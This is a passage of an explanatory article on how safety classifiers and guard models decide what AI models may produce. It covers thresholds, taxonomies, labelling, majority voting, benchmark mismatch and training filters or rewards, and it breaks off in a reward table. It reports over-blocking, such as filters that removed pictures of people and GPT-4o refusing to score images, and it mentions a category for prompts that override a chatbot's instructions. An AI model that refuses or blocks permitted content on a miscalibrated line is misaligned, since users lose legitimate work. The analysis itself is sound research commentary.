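# Who decides what an AI model must not produce when a safety classifier draws the line

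## What a safety classifier is and where training uses it

A safety classifier is a model that takes a piece of text or an image and returns a verdict or score on whether it is unsafe. Companies that offer chatbots and image generators use these classifiers to screen users' requests and the system's outputs. Developers also use them when training a generative model, where the verdicts help determine what the model will be able or inclined to produce. Many teams use an off-the-shelf classifier built by somebody else, without retraining it or rewriting its policy.

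*Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (Vysotskyi, Kohut and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case. Researchers at the software company SoftServe and the Ukrainian Catholic University wanted to stop Stable Diffusion 1.5, an openly available image generator, from making NSFW pictures. NSFW, short for "not safe for work", is a loose internet label for sexual or otherwise explicit content. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earns a high number, called the reward signal. They took the reward from a free detector on Hugging Face, a site where people share models. The less likely the detector rated a picture to be NSFW, the higher the reward.

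The model card for that detector, Falconsai's *nsfw_image_detection*, describes a training set of about 80,000 proprietary images sorted into two classes, "normal" and "nsfw". The card neither defines these classes nor identifies who sorted the images. It reports 98 percent accuracy, which presumably means agreement with that same sorting. It also lists more than six million downloads in a month.

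Vysotskyi's team chose the goal and the detector. Unnamed people had sorted 80,000 pictures into two categories for purposes unrelated to this project, and their sorting determined what the image generator may draw. The team acknowledged this dependence, writing that the method's performance is "bounded by the fidelity and coverage of these rewards".

### From a score to a verdict

Classifiers differ in their inputs and outputs. The Falconsai detector takes a picture and gives a probability for each of its two classes. NudeNet, another free detector, draws boxes around body parts and gives each box a label and a confidence score. For text, developers mostly use guard models, which are safety classifiers built from a language model. *ShieldGemma* (Google's ShieldGemma Team, 2024) describes one that takes a written policy, a user's prompt and, optionally, a chatbot's answer. The model generates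 "Yes" or "No" to indicate whether the text breaks the policy, and a formula turns the relative likelihood of the two words into a probability. Other guard models give only the verdict. A newer guard model, NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Content Safety* (2026), handles images as well as prompts and responses.

To turn a score into a decision, somebody has to choose a threshold, the score above which content counts as unsafe. Thresholds vary a good deal even for a single detector. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) uses NudeNet's default threshold of 0.2, *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* (2026) uses 0.5, and Vysotskyi and colleagues used 0.6 when they tested their finished model. A picture whose highest confidence for an exposed breast is 0.4 counts as nudity in the first project but not in the other two.

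The categories vary too. *Haste Makes Waste?* counts five categories of exposed body part, covering buttocks, female breasts, genitals and anus. The total that Vysotskyi's team reports also includes armpits, bellies and feet, which account for slightly more than half of the detections for the older Stable Diffusion 1.4 (381 of 743).

Whatever the threshold, a classifier flags some harmless items (false positives) and passes some unsafe ones (false negatives). In its guidance for developers, Google warns of both and advises them to seek a balance by adjusting the threshold. To see what adjusting it does, suppose a team runs 1,000 images through a detector, and careful human judges would call 100 of them unsafe and 900 harmless.

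| Threshold | Unsafe images caught | Unsafe images missed (false negatives) | Harmless images flagged (false positives) | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 70 | 30 | 9 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 45 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 98 | 2 | 180 | 20% |

The false positive rate in the last column is the share of harmless items that the classifier wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 catches eight more unsafe pictures but wrongly flags 135 more harmless ones. At 0.2, nearly two thirds of the pictures the detector flags are harmless, because there were so many more harmless pictures than unsafe ones. A better detector could reduce both kinds of error, but changing the threshold reduces one only by increasing the other. The rate is also an average, so it doesn't show whether the 180 wrongly flagged pictures are mostly of one kind of person, as they may be.

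### Filtering, rewarding and measuring

Developers use these verdicts in three places. The first is before training, when the team runs a classifier over the data it has collected and discards what scores too high, so that the model never learns from it. *NSFW Classifier*, a page in the manual for NeMo Curator, chip maker NVIDIA's toolkit for preparing training data, says, "Removing unsafe content is common in most data processing pipelines".

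Developers need to do little to filter images with the toolkit. Its 2026 documentation page, NVIDIA's *NSFW Filter*, describes a ready-made stage that scores each image from 0 to 1 and drops those above a threshold, which is 0.5 by default. On first use, the software downloads the detector, a file of about 20 megabytes, from LAION, a non-profit that publishes large image datasets. NVIDIA advises developers to review a sample of scores and calibrate the threshold. A developer who skips that step filters with LAION's detector at NVIDIA's default threshold and may never have looked at a rejected image.

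The documentation doesn't make clear what the filter is for. The 2026 page describes the target as "explicit or unsafe content", whereas the older page describes the same detector as a test for sexually explicit material. A photograph of a wound could fit the first description but probably not the second.

Some teams combine several detectors. Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) built *MONET*, an open dataset of 103.8 million images for training image generators. They ran two free NSFW detectors and one of their own, and removed an image if any of the three flagged it. They chose this rule to keep false negatives low "at the cost of some false positives", and it removed 1.19 million images. They then audited the remaining images that most resembled known NSFW pictures, which could reveal unsafe images the detectors had missed but not harmless ones they had removed. Anyone who trains on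 MONET inherits this filtering choice, even without running a classifier.

Such losses can show in the finished model, as they did with Stable Diffusion 2.0 in 2022. Stability AI had filtered the training images with LAION's detector, at a threshold of 0.1 according to Microsoft's *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*, a catalogue page for the successor model. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) concedes that the filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", so that users had to work harder to get pictures of people, but it gives no count. To reduce false positives, the company then loosened the filter by raising the threshold to 0.98, almost the top of the scale, and trained the model for another 155,000 steps.

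The classifier can also supply the reward. Vysotskyi's team used the detector's raw score, which required no threshold. Han and Lee (2026), in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, combined NudeNet's score with one from OpenAI's moderation service. Calling both at every step was slow, so they trained a small network to imitate the combined score and took most of the reward from that network. Their system therefore learned a boundary largely copied from those of two other organisations.

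Chat models are also trained on the verdicts of safety classifiers. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on the verdicts of Jev, a commercial safety judge, and in other runs on those of WildGuard, an open guard model from the research institute Allen AI. They observe that safety training increasingly replaces human preference labels with automated judges. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) presents reward signals as one application of the guard model it introduces.

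After training, developers check whether it worked by generating a batch of outputs and counting how many a classifier flags. If the same classifier supplied the training reward, a good result is close to guaranteed, because training has pushed the model towards outputs that this classifier passes. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (2026) calls this "a circular dependency" and uses other models as judges. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-4o, refused to score some of the pictures, and the researchers counted every refusal as an unsafe image, so a rule of OpenAI's affected the measurement. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) uses NudeNet to guide the training and a different detector for the main count. Vysotskyi and colleagues likewise trained with one detector and tested with another, which found 40 exposed body parts in their model's pictures.

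A second classifier is a weaker check than it appears, because classifiers tend to make the same mistakes. Lee and colleagues took 267 chatbot answers that people had labelled harmful and found that the classifier Jev confidently passed 30 of them. Llama Guard 3, Meta's guard model, confidently missed 15 of those 30, when about three would be expected if the two erred independently. The test doesn't show whether false positives overlap as much, because Jev made no confident false positives in it. A count of flagged outputs is also a poor way to find false positives, because it falls both when a model stops drawing nudes and when the model stops drawing swimmers whom the detector used to mistake for nudes.

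All three uses differ from the more familiar one, in which a classifier checks the model's finished text or picture and the application withholds whatever is flagged. Google notes that most popular chatbots then show a canned apology. Such a filter makes the same false positives, but they are easier to notice and reverse. A developer who learns of them can raise the threshold or remove the filter, and the model still has all its original abilities.

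Changing the setting was not enough to fix Stable Diffusion 2.0, because the model had already learned from a dataset with too few images of people, so the repair took more training. Some training is easier to undo. A developer who kept the earlier version can go back to it, and Han and Lee leave the image generator unchanged and train a separate steering component, which could be detached. People who use a finished model can rarely do either, and they have no way of knowing whether an odd refusal or a badly drawn figure was caused by a false positive during training.

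### Writing, interpreting and applying a rule

A classifier's verdict combines writing a rule, interpreting it and applying it. Writing the rule means stating in words what is forbidden. Interpreting it means deciding what those words cover in a case they don't settle. Applying it means giving a verdict on a particular item and attaching the consequence. In a legal system, legislatures, courts and officials roughly divide this work, and each can see what the others have done.

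With ShieldGemma, one can still distinguish writing the policy from interpreting and applying it. Google wrote a policy under which sexually explicit content includes "lewd content" but medical terms and sex education are permitted. Three raters judged each training example against the policy, and the majority vote became the label. The raters had to interpret the policy to settle questions such as whether a bath scene in a novel is lewd. The finished classifier applies their interpretation to new text by extending the pattern in their votes, without any rater looking at the new case.

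Raters sometimes add to the rule they are applying. The instructions for labelling WildGuard's data, in the version that *Jagged Judges* (2026) reproduces, list several kinds of harm and then ask raters to mark anything harmful by common sense "by your best judgment", even if it does not fit the list. Even without such an instruction, a taxonomy, the list of forbidden categories with their definitions, leaves much to decide. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which introduces another guard model, points out that categories such as self-harm or violence contain both harmful and legitimate uses: "A taxonomy labels data, it does not specify a decision boundary."

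The Falconsai detector has no published rule. Whoever sorted the pictures made the rule and interpreted it as they went, and the only record of it is the pattern in how they sorted them. Yahoo had already called the definition of NSFW material "subjective" in its documentation for open_nsfw, an early free detector, and added that what is objectionable in one context can be suitable in another, as quoted in *Image Synthesis from Yahoo's open_nsfw*.

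A developer who sets the threshold, or leaves it at the default of 0.5, is interpreting the rule as well as applying it, so the choice fits none of the three acts neatly. The threshold is somewhat like a standard of proof, since it fixes how high a score must be before a consequence follows and doesn't change the written definition of the offence. But borderline items tend to have middling scores, so changing the threshold changes which kinds of picture count as unsafe. At a threshold of 0.1, LAION's detector removed a great many pictures of people from Stable Diffusion's training data, though nobody had written a rule against pictures of people.

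## Where a classifier's line comes from

Five choices determine where a classifier's line falls: the taxonomy, the labelling instructions, who does the labelling, the mix of training examples and the threshold. The builders usually make the first four, so a developer who downloads the finished model can set only the threshold. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026), a paper on software for writing and sharing safety policies, argues that organisations relying on ready-made guard models do not control the policies behind them, and that the published descriptions are typically vague.

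Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, is a convenient case to follow, because the team describes most of these choices in some detail.

### The taxonomy

The Qwen team wrote its own list, which has eight categories for a chatbot's answers: violence, non-violent crime, sexual content, personal information, suicide and self-harm, unethical acts, politically sensitive topics and copyright violation. A ninth, for users' prompts only, covers explicit attempts to override the chatbot's instructions. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* defines each category in a sentence or two, and the definitions differ from Google's. Qwen's violence category includes "depictions of violence" without qualification, whereas *ShieldGemma* exempts violent incidents that have a historical or educational context. A school textbook's account of a massacre is therefore arguably unsafe under Qwen's wording and safe under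 Google's. Google's list of six harms has no category for politics or copyright.

Other builders have borrowed their lists. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) takes its list from S-Eval, an existing safety benchmark with 9 major risk dimensions and 28 categories, on the grounds that a new standard "could introduce its own biases and inconsistencies". Llama Guard began with Meta's own six categories and later adopted the 13 hazards of MLCommons, an industry consortium (*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, 2026). *SingGuard* (2026) has more than 80 fine-grained risk types under eight main headings, one of which is animal abuse. A developer who trains on a guard model's verdicts may therefore be enforcing a list that the guard's builders did not write.

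Image classifiers differ even more in what they cover. In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) took 11 categories of unsafe image from OpenAI's content policy for its image generator DALL·E. They read the documentation and training data of five widely used detectors to see which of those categories each detector was built to find.

| Detector | Categories covered, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Q16 | 9 (all except sexual content and spam) |
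| MultiHeaded | 5 (hate, violence, sexual, shocking and political content) |
| NSFW_Detector | 2 (sexual content and harassment) |
| Stable Diffusion's safety filter | 1 (sexual content) |
| NudeNet | 1 (sexual content) |

The matching took some interpretation because Q16 sorts pictures into "morally positive" and "morally negative", and the researchers had to check its training data to learn that the negative side included harm, inequality and degradation. Many research teams run Q16 and NudeNet together and treat a picture as unsafe if either flags it. This combination covers ten of the categories, whereas a team that uses NudeNet alone in effect defines "unsafe" as nudity.

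Two classifiers for the same category can draw the line in different places. Q16 flagged 17 percent of harmless images and missed 31 percent of hateful ones. OpenAI's GPT-4V, a general model that Qu and colleagues prompted to act as a classifier, flagged 43 percent of the harmless images and missed 14 percent of the hateful ones.

### The labelling instructions

To apply a taxonomy, somebody has to turn it into a question that a labeller can answer about a single item, and the form of the question affects the answer. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) found that people label objects differently when asked a factual question than when asked whether the object breaks a rule that depends on those facts. A labeller might agree that a photograph shows a bare breast and still deny that it breaks a rule against nudity, because the woman is feeding a baby. The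 paper also found that training a model on factual labels and then using it to judge whether rules are broken introduces a notable error. NudeNet's labels are factual because they name body parts. The projects that count those parts as nudity skip the question of whether the image breaks a rule.

The instructions also specify which text to judge. Qwen's policy is stricter on prompts than on answers. A prompt is unsafe if it raises a potentially harmful topic or tries to elicit an unsafe reply, while an answer is unsafe only if it delivers harmful information or advice. Labellers don't always judge the text they are asked to. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) examines DICES, a set of 350 chatbot conversations with safety ratings from 123 people each. Raters were asked to judge the chatbot's reply, but some marked a conversation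 unsafe because the user had behaved badly, even when the chatbot had responded well.

Qu's team also had to decide whether a nude in the style of an oil painting counts as sexual content. They chose to judge a picture by what it shows and the intent behind it, whatever its artistic form, but conceded in a footnote that the question is still open.

### The people or models that label

Qwen3Guard's training set has over 1.19 million examples, too many for a team to label by hand. People wrote and labelled some of the text, but language models produced much of the set. The team gave these models seed prompts for each category and had them write more prompts, sometimes around a keyword such as "TNT". They also paired dangerous requests with similarly worded harmless ones ("How to make a bomb", "How to make a cake") so that Qwen3Guard would not learn to treat the word "make" as a sign of danger.

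Several versions of Qwen then labelled the unlabelled examples, and the team combined their verdicts by a vote, using a small hand-labelled set as a reference. On a validation set labelled by people, the combined verdicts reached an F1 score above 0.9. F1 is a common measure of how well a classifier reproduces a set of reference labels. It combines precision, the share of flagged items that the reference labels call unsafe, with recall, the share of items labelled unsafe that the classifier flags:

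F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The result is high only if precision and recall are both high, and papers often multiply it by 100. If both are 0.9, then according to the human labels, a tenth of the flagged items are harmless and a tenth of the unsafe items are not flagged. So a few people's judgments on a small set constrained the labels of a very large one, but somewhat loosely. Most of the mismatches are probably on borderline items, where the position of the line matters most.

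In a later step, the team trained models on one half of the data and used them to improve the labels of the other half, with a larger Qwen model as teacher. The team describes this as filtering out noise, and it raises the guard's scores by about half a point to one point on average. But this kind of correction pulls unusual labels towards what the rest of the data would predict, whether they are mistakes or deliberate exceptions.

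ShieldGemma's labels depended more directly on human raters, but even there a model helped choose what they saw. Google's team collected about 134,000 candidate texts and used an earlier Gemma model to pick 15,000 for rating, favouring those on which that model was least certain. After the rating, the team created more examples by swapping identity terms, such as one nationality for another. Each new version kept the original label, and people checked for bad substitutions. This method assumes that a sentence deserves the same label whichever group it mentions, a reasonable rule for most sentences but one the raters never voted on.

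Changing the labeller would change many labels. Oesterling and colleagues had five language models, two from OpenAI and three from the Qwen family, judge chatbot answers about drugs and weapons from BeaverTails, a widely used safety dataset. Every pair of models, including pairs from the same family, disagreed on 10 to 20 percent of the answers. BeaverTails comes without detailed labelling guidelines, so each model applied its own standard of safety. The researchers suspect that human labellers would disagree more, and earlier work supports this, but they did not measure it.

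### What a majority vote discards

When labellers disagree, most teams treat the majority's label as correct. In UnsafeBench, a typical case, two of the paper's authors labelled each picture independently, and a third decided where they differed. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.47, which counts as moderate, even though all three were colleagues who had read the same definitions. The published labels of safe and unsafe don't show how often they disagreed.

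Majority voting is a sensible remedy for carelessness, because two of three raters will seldom press the wrong button on the same item. But Oesterling's team distinguish carelessness and misunderstanding from disagreements that arise because the policy is ambiguous or the raters hold different values. In DICES, some raters marked an answer unsafe because the chatbot had changed the subject instead of objecting to what the user said. Others objected to friendly follow-up questions about a harmful topic. The expert labels count both kinds of answer as safe, but the policy did not clearly settle either point, so the dissenting raters had not made a mistake. Better training would help with misunderstanding and a clearer policy would help with ambiguity, but a conflict of values requires a decision about whose values to follow. A two-to-one vote produces the same label in all these cases, so someone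 who sees only the label can't tell which remedy was needed.

Majority voting also shrinks a minority's influence below its share of the population. Suppose one person in five considers pictures of women bathing in a river ordinary and the rest call them unsafe. If a single random rater labels each picture, about 20 percent will be labeled "safe". With a majority vote of three random raters, that drops to about 10 percent, and with five, to about 6 percent. Adding raters makes the labels more consistent but removes the minority's view almost completely.

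*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such minorities follow demographic lines when people rate images. Its dataset, DIVE, contains 1,000 pairs of a prompt and the image generated from it. All came from an earlier contest in which participants submitted images they considered unsafe, and the researchers favoured pairs on which earlier raters had disagreed. They recruited 637 people in the United States and Britain, spread evenly across 30 groups defined by gender, three age bands and five ethnicities. Each person rated about 50 pairs on a five-point scale, once for how harmful they found the image and once for how harmful they thought others would find it. Between 20 and 30 people rated each pair.

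The groups differed less than one might expect. On the scale from 0 to 4, Black raters gave an average personal harm score of 1.2 and White raters 0.77. The probability that a Black rater gave a higher score than a White rater was 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. Women averaged 1.08 and men 0.85, while the three age groups had nearly the same average. The gaps narrowed when raters estimated the harm to others.

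Individuals disagreed with each other much more. Overall agreement was 0.24, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Among groups defined by age and ethnicity, Black raters aged 18 to 27 were the most cohesive, with agreement of 0.33 among themselves and 0.24 with everybody else. A rater's group therefore helps only slightly in predicting how that person will judge a picture, and a single rater can't stand in for a group.

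The differences between groups still change outcomes in small panels. The researchers simulated an ordinary safety review 100 times, each time drawing five ratings from one group and five from everyone else. Among the 450 pairs chosen for possible bias or stereotyping, panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters tended to flag 24 to 28 pairs (5 or 6 percent) that the remaining raters passed. The set had been selected for being contentious.

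The team also ran two off-the-shelf classifiers on the pictures: LlavaGuard, a guard model for images, and ShieldGemma 2, the image version of Google's guard. LlavaGuard labeled 34 percent of the pairs unsafe, and ShieldGemma 2 labeled 25 percent unsafe, at a threshold of 0.5. Professional raters with training in safety policy had flagged 24 percent. Although these totals are similar, the two classifiers and the professionals did not all agree on 40 percent of the pairs. All three rated 51 percent safe and 9 percent unsafe.

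All three missed many of the pictures showing bias, going by the diverse raters' most common rating. They did better on explicit pictures, and LlavaGuard and the professionals also did better on violent ones. The study's appendix charts how closely each classifier follows each demographic group, but Rastogi and colleagues don't conclude from it which group the classifiers match best. They do report that Black raters agreed more closely with the professionals on bias. Because they had no demographic information on the professionals, they couldn't separate the effect of policy training from that of background.

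Oesterling's team looked for the same thing in the text conversations of DICES. They fitted a simple set of rules to each demographic group's majority verdicts and compared it with the rules that fitted the overall majority. Most groups had distinct rules that identified conversations the group called unsafe but the majority called safe. In one conversation, a user insisted that the earth is flat, and the chatbot replied kindly before changing the subject to Mount Everest. Millennial raters considered this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

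The method can detect a minority's reasons for calling a text harmful but not its reasons for calling one harmless, because the method's rules can only make a text count as more unsafe. The researchers suggest adding the minority groups' rules to those of the majority, so that the classifier also catches what any one group considers harmful. That would protect people whom the majority leaves exposed to harm, but it wouldn't help people whose ordinary speech or pictures the majority calls unsafe, and it would probably make the classifier flag more harmless content.

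### The mix of training examples

A classifier's builders can move the line without changing any definition or label, by changing the ratio of safe to unsafe examples it learns from. When the Qwen team did this in preliminary experiments, borderline test items switched from one verdict to the other.

A classifier learns from its training data how common unsafe content is, and it relies on that estimate when an item's features are inconclusive. Training sets seldom have the same proportions as real use, where most content is harmless, so the builders decide the ratio, whether or not they see it as a policy decision.

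The Qwen team used the effect to identify controversial content. They split their data into two halves and trained a strict model and a loose model on each half, using different ratios. Each pair of models then labelled the half it had not seen, and items that received conflicting labels were marked "controversial". The finished guard classifies content as safe, controversial or unsafe.

Qwen's policy defines controversial content as content whose harmfulness depends on context or may be judged differently across applications. The procedure instead finds items whose verdict changes with the training ratio, which will often be the same items. But if people are bitterly divided over a subject and the training labels all lean one way, the strict and loose models may well agree, and the item won't be labeled controversial. The procedure still improves on a plain majority vote, because it shows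 users that a borderline exists and roughly where the builders think it is.

### The threshold

Qwen3Guard labels content as safe, controversial or unsafe. Users who rely on these labels choose between a strict mode, which treats controversial items as unsafe, and a loose mode, which treats them as safe, rather than setting a numerical threshold. The Qwen team set the boundaries for both modes. Classifiers that return scores allow finer adjustment, but the scores are harder to interpret than they look.

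In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) tested seven systems that companies offer or recommend for detecting hate speech. They built more than 1.3 million sentences from a template that combined "all" or "some" with one of 125 groups and a phrase. Most of the sentences were hateful, and some included a call to action. OpenAI's and Mistral's dedicated moderation services return a score and a verdict. Neither company explains much about its threshold, but the researchers could infer it from the results. OpenAI's service appears to flag a sentence at a score of about 0.40, and Mistral's at scores above 0.629.

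Mistral's service gave the hateful sentences an average score of 0.943, the highest of the seven systems, although those two numbers alone would make it look like the more lenient service. For hateful sentences about "woke people", its average was also 0.943, while OpenAI's was 0.417, barely above OpenAI's apparent threshold. A score of 0.5 can mean different things in different classifiers, so a developer who switches classifiers but keeps the old threshold unintentionally moves the line.

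No threshold can reconcile classifiers that rank items differently. Fasching and Lelkes also tested positive sentences, some of them about members of the Ku Klux Klan. Mistral's service scored these above 0.99 and OpenAI's scored them at 0.03. Either result is defensible, depending on whether praise for members of a racist organisation is hateful. In the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, Lelkes calls private technology companies "the de facto arbiters of what speech is permissible" and objects that they lack a consistent standard.

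### One guard model, several benchmarks

Builders settle all this differently, so a guard model's benchmark score partly measures how closely its policy resembles the benchmark's. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* contains much evidence of this. The table gives F1 scores, multiplied by 100, on two English prompt sets, Aegis and OpenAI Moderation, and on a Chinese set that the Qwen team made. NemoGuard is a guard model from NVIDIA, and PolyGuard is a multilingual one.

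| Guard model | Aegis | OpenAI Moderation | Qwen's political prompts (Chinese) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 89.4 | 72.1 | 17.8 |
| PolyGuard | 90.3 | 74.1 | 48.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 71.5 | 79.5 | 19.8 |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 70.3 | 82.1 | 13.0 |
| NemoGuard | 81.4 | 81.0 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B), strict | 91.4 | 68.8 | 88.6 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B), loose | 76.0 | 81.3 | 72.3 |

WildGuard suits Aegis well but is too strict for OpenAI's set, whose labels are more permissive. ShieldGemma shows the opposite pattern. On the two English sets, Qwen3Guard resembles WildGuard in strict mode and ShieldGemma in loose mode. Both rows use the same model, so the 15-point drop on Aegis and the 12-point gain on OpenAI's set when switching from strict to loose mode come entirely from how the user treats "controversial" items.

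This also affects the headline comparison with PolyGuard. The Qwen team reports that Qwen3Guard averages 90.0 over seven English prompt sets, ahead of PolyGuard's 87.0, but that average uses whichever mode scored better on each set. In either mode alone, Qwen3Guard averages about 86, slightly behind PolyGuard. A developer has to pick a mode without a benchmark that shows which is right.

*CourtGuard* (2026) ran into the same problem when it re-examined samples from several benchmarks under one policy, which combined the MLCommons and OpenAI rules, and had to reverse some of the labels. It stresses that a reversal doesn't mean the original label was wrong, since the benchmark may have assumed a different policy. *GLiGuard* (2026) reviewed its own guard model's errors by hand and concluded that a substantial share came from debatable labels, including some that marked prompts about lethal methods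 as safe. Builders have an interest in blaming the benchmark, but their examples are persuasive.

The widest gap is on the Chinese political prompts. Qwen labeled 862 of the 1,412 prompts harmful. Rival guard models score between 5.7 and 48.3, while the three sizes of Qwen3Guard score between 84 and 89 in strict mode. NemoGuard's score of 5.7 means it caught between 25 and 41 of the 862, depending on how many harmless prompts it also flagged. A program that flagged every prompt would score about 76, higher than Qwen3Guard scores in loose mode.

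A difference of policy is a likelier explanation for the rivals' results than weak Chinese, since NemoGuard scores 60.7 and WildGuard 82.0 on a Chinese translation of WildGuard's test prompts. F1 here measures agreement with Qwen's labels, and Qwen's taxonomy forbids the deliberate spread of false claims about government actions, historical events or public figures. ShieldGemma has no such category, so when it passes one of these prompts it may be applying Google's policy correctly. The rivals may also miss the Chinese political references in some prompts they would otherwise flag. Because the set is in-house, outsiders can't easily tell these explanations apart or check how closely the labels follow the written definition.

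The political prompts also count towards the average a developer might use to choose a guard model for Chinese. Averaged over the three Chinese prompt sets, the largest Qwen3Guard leads PolyGuard by almost 17 points, but by about 5 without the political set.

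## How training passes the classifier's verdicts to the model

A developer can use a classifier's verdicts to filter the model's training data or to reward the model's outputs. Filtering limits what the model learns about, while rewards leave most of that knowledge in place and change what the model does with it.

### Filtering the data

A filter removes the whole of any item that scores above the threshold, so if the classifier mistakes a web page about breast cancer for pornography, the training data loses the page's medical content. Developers can instead keep a flagged item by having a language model rewrite it, or by tagging it as unsafe and letting the new model learn what the tag means.

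In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried all of these on a small language model. Their safety scores started with a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, which followed the team's written instructions to rate 10,000 samples of web text from 0 (safe) to 5. The team trained a lightweight classifier to reproduce those ratings, gave the same instructions to a Qwen model, and ran both over the training data. They compared candidate classifiers on held-out ratings, so a classifier did well if it agreed with OpenAI's model.

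The team gave each text the higher of its two scores to miss as little unsafe material as possible. As with MONET's three detectors, this produces more false positives. If each scorer rates 5 percent of harmless texts too high and their errors are independent, nearly 10 percent of harmless texts get too high a score.

The team then treated each text according to its score. Llama-3.1-8B rewrote texts with scores of 1 to 3 in an educational style. Texts with scores of 4 or 5 became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and later short moral lessons. The team also scattered a special marker through unsafe text. When the finished model writes, a program looks one step ahead and discards the half of the possible continuations most likely to produce the marker.

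The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded after further training on school mathematics, which tends to weaken a model's safety training.

| Training data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All the web text, unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only texts with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten texts | 33.6% |
| With refusal dialogues as well | 25.1% |
| With moral lessons as well | 20.0% |
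| With the unsafe marker as well | 8.4% |

Removing all suspicious material from the training data made the model slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model can't learn how to respond to unsafe material if it has never seen any. The paper is less clear about refusals of harmless requests. Its introduction reports a modest increase, but its evaluation on 300 harmless requests that sound harmful shows none.

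Rewriting avoids the loss of a whole page, but it leaves another decision to a model. The paper's example is a caption from a collection of historical images, describing a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, in which two of the Black victims are still hanging. In the rewritten version, a child asks about a picture of people hanging from trees, and a parent explains that "some people in our country did very hurtful things to others". The printed opening mentions racism but omits the place, the year and the fact that the victims were Black. The original was a sober historical record, and nobody at the archive or on the research team had to read the version that replaced it.

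Filters can also remove one group's writing far more often than another's. The best-known case involved a word list rather than a classifier. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) audited C4, a cleaned copy of part of the web that Google had made for training language models. Google's filter dropped every page that contained a word from a public list of obscene and offensive terms. Using a statistical model to identify each page's likely dialect, the auditors estimated that the filter had removed 42 percent of pages in African American English, a dialect spoken by many Black Americans, 32 percent in Hispanic-aligned English and about 6 percent in White-aligned English. Pages that mentioned sexual orientation, using words such as "lesbian" or "gay", were also especially likely to be removed, though many were neither offensive nor sexual. Unlike a word list,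 a classifier can take account of context, but it may also learn from its labels to treat the same words as warning signs.

### What unsafe training images do

The case for filtering images assumes that unsafe training pictures lead to unsafe outputs. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) tested this in *No Safe Dose* by training the same image generator several times on sets with different shares of unsafe pictures. A picture counted as unsafe if the guard model LlavaGuard flagged it, which it did for 96,000 of the 7.94 million pictures, or 1.2 percent. The team removed the flagged pictures from one version of the training set and duplicated them in others. They then gave each model 1,000 ordinary prompts and 9,000 adversarial ones meant to elicit unsafe pictures, and used LlavaGuard to judge the results.

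| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe outputs, ordinary prompts | Unsafe outputs, adversarial prompts | Unsafe outputs, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2% | 18.3% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 0.9% | 22.8% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 28.2% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 0.5% | 29.2% | 26.4% |

Unsafe training pictures make a model produce more unsafe outputs, but only when people ask for unsafe pictures. Their share of the training set matters more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe pictures led to 26.2 percent unsafe outputs in a set of one million, against 20.6 percent in the set of nearly eight million. Three other classifiers gave different figures from LlavaGuard's for how many outputs were unsafe, but the pattern was much the same. The effect was strongest for nudity and sexual content. The researchers found no significant link for hate and self-harm, which depend more on how one interprets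 a scene.

Even the model that trained on no flagged pictures produced unsafe ones for 18.3 percent of the adversarial prompts. To test whether LlavaGuard had missed too many unsafe pictures, the team built a stricter set, keeping a picture only if all four classifiers passed it. Unsafe outputs fell from 16.6 to 13.6 percent. The researchers conclude that the generator can probably compose unsafe scenes from individually safe material.

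The stricter filter discarded another 14.7 percent of the pictures that LlavaGuard had passed, more than a million. At least two of the other three classifiers flagged only 1.0 percent of the pictures LlavaGuard had passed. Only one classifier had therefore flagged more than nine in ten of the extra pictures removed, and many of these were probably false positives. Friedrich and colleagues report that ordinary filtering does not measurably reduce image quality. Their measures compare a model's pictures as a whole with real photographs, check how well the pictures fit the prompt and estimate whether people would like them. These measures would be unlikely to show that one kind of person had become rarer in the pictures.

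Dropping all suspect material made Maini's language model less safe but Friedrich's image generator safer. This is probably because a chat model stays safe by recognising and refusing harmful requests, which requires some knowledge of harm. The image generator never refuses anything, so it can become safer only by getting worse at drawing certain things. Its safety also declined with further training. When Friedrich's team trained the cleanest model further on a small set of attractive pictures that all four classifiers rated safe, its rate of unsafe outputs rose from 16.6 to 25.3 percent.

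### The classifier as reward

When a classifier supplies the reward for reinforcement learning, it classifies every new attempt, so its errors affect the model repeatedly.

The Qwen team tried this with Qwen3Guard and a small chat model, Qwen3-4B, which can answer directly or write out its reasoning first in a "thinking" mode. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* compares two rewards. One depends only on the guard's verdict. The other, a hybrid, adds a helpfulness score (h) from another model and penalises refusals, which Qwen3Guard also detects.

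| What the model produces | Guard-only reward | Hybrid reward |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reasoning or an unsafe answer | 0 | −10 or h, whichever is lower |
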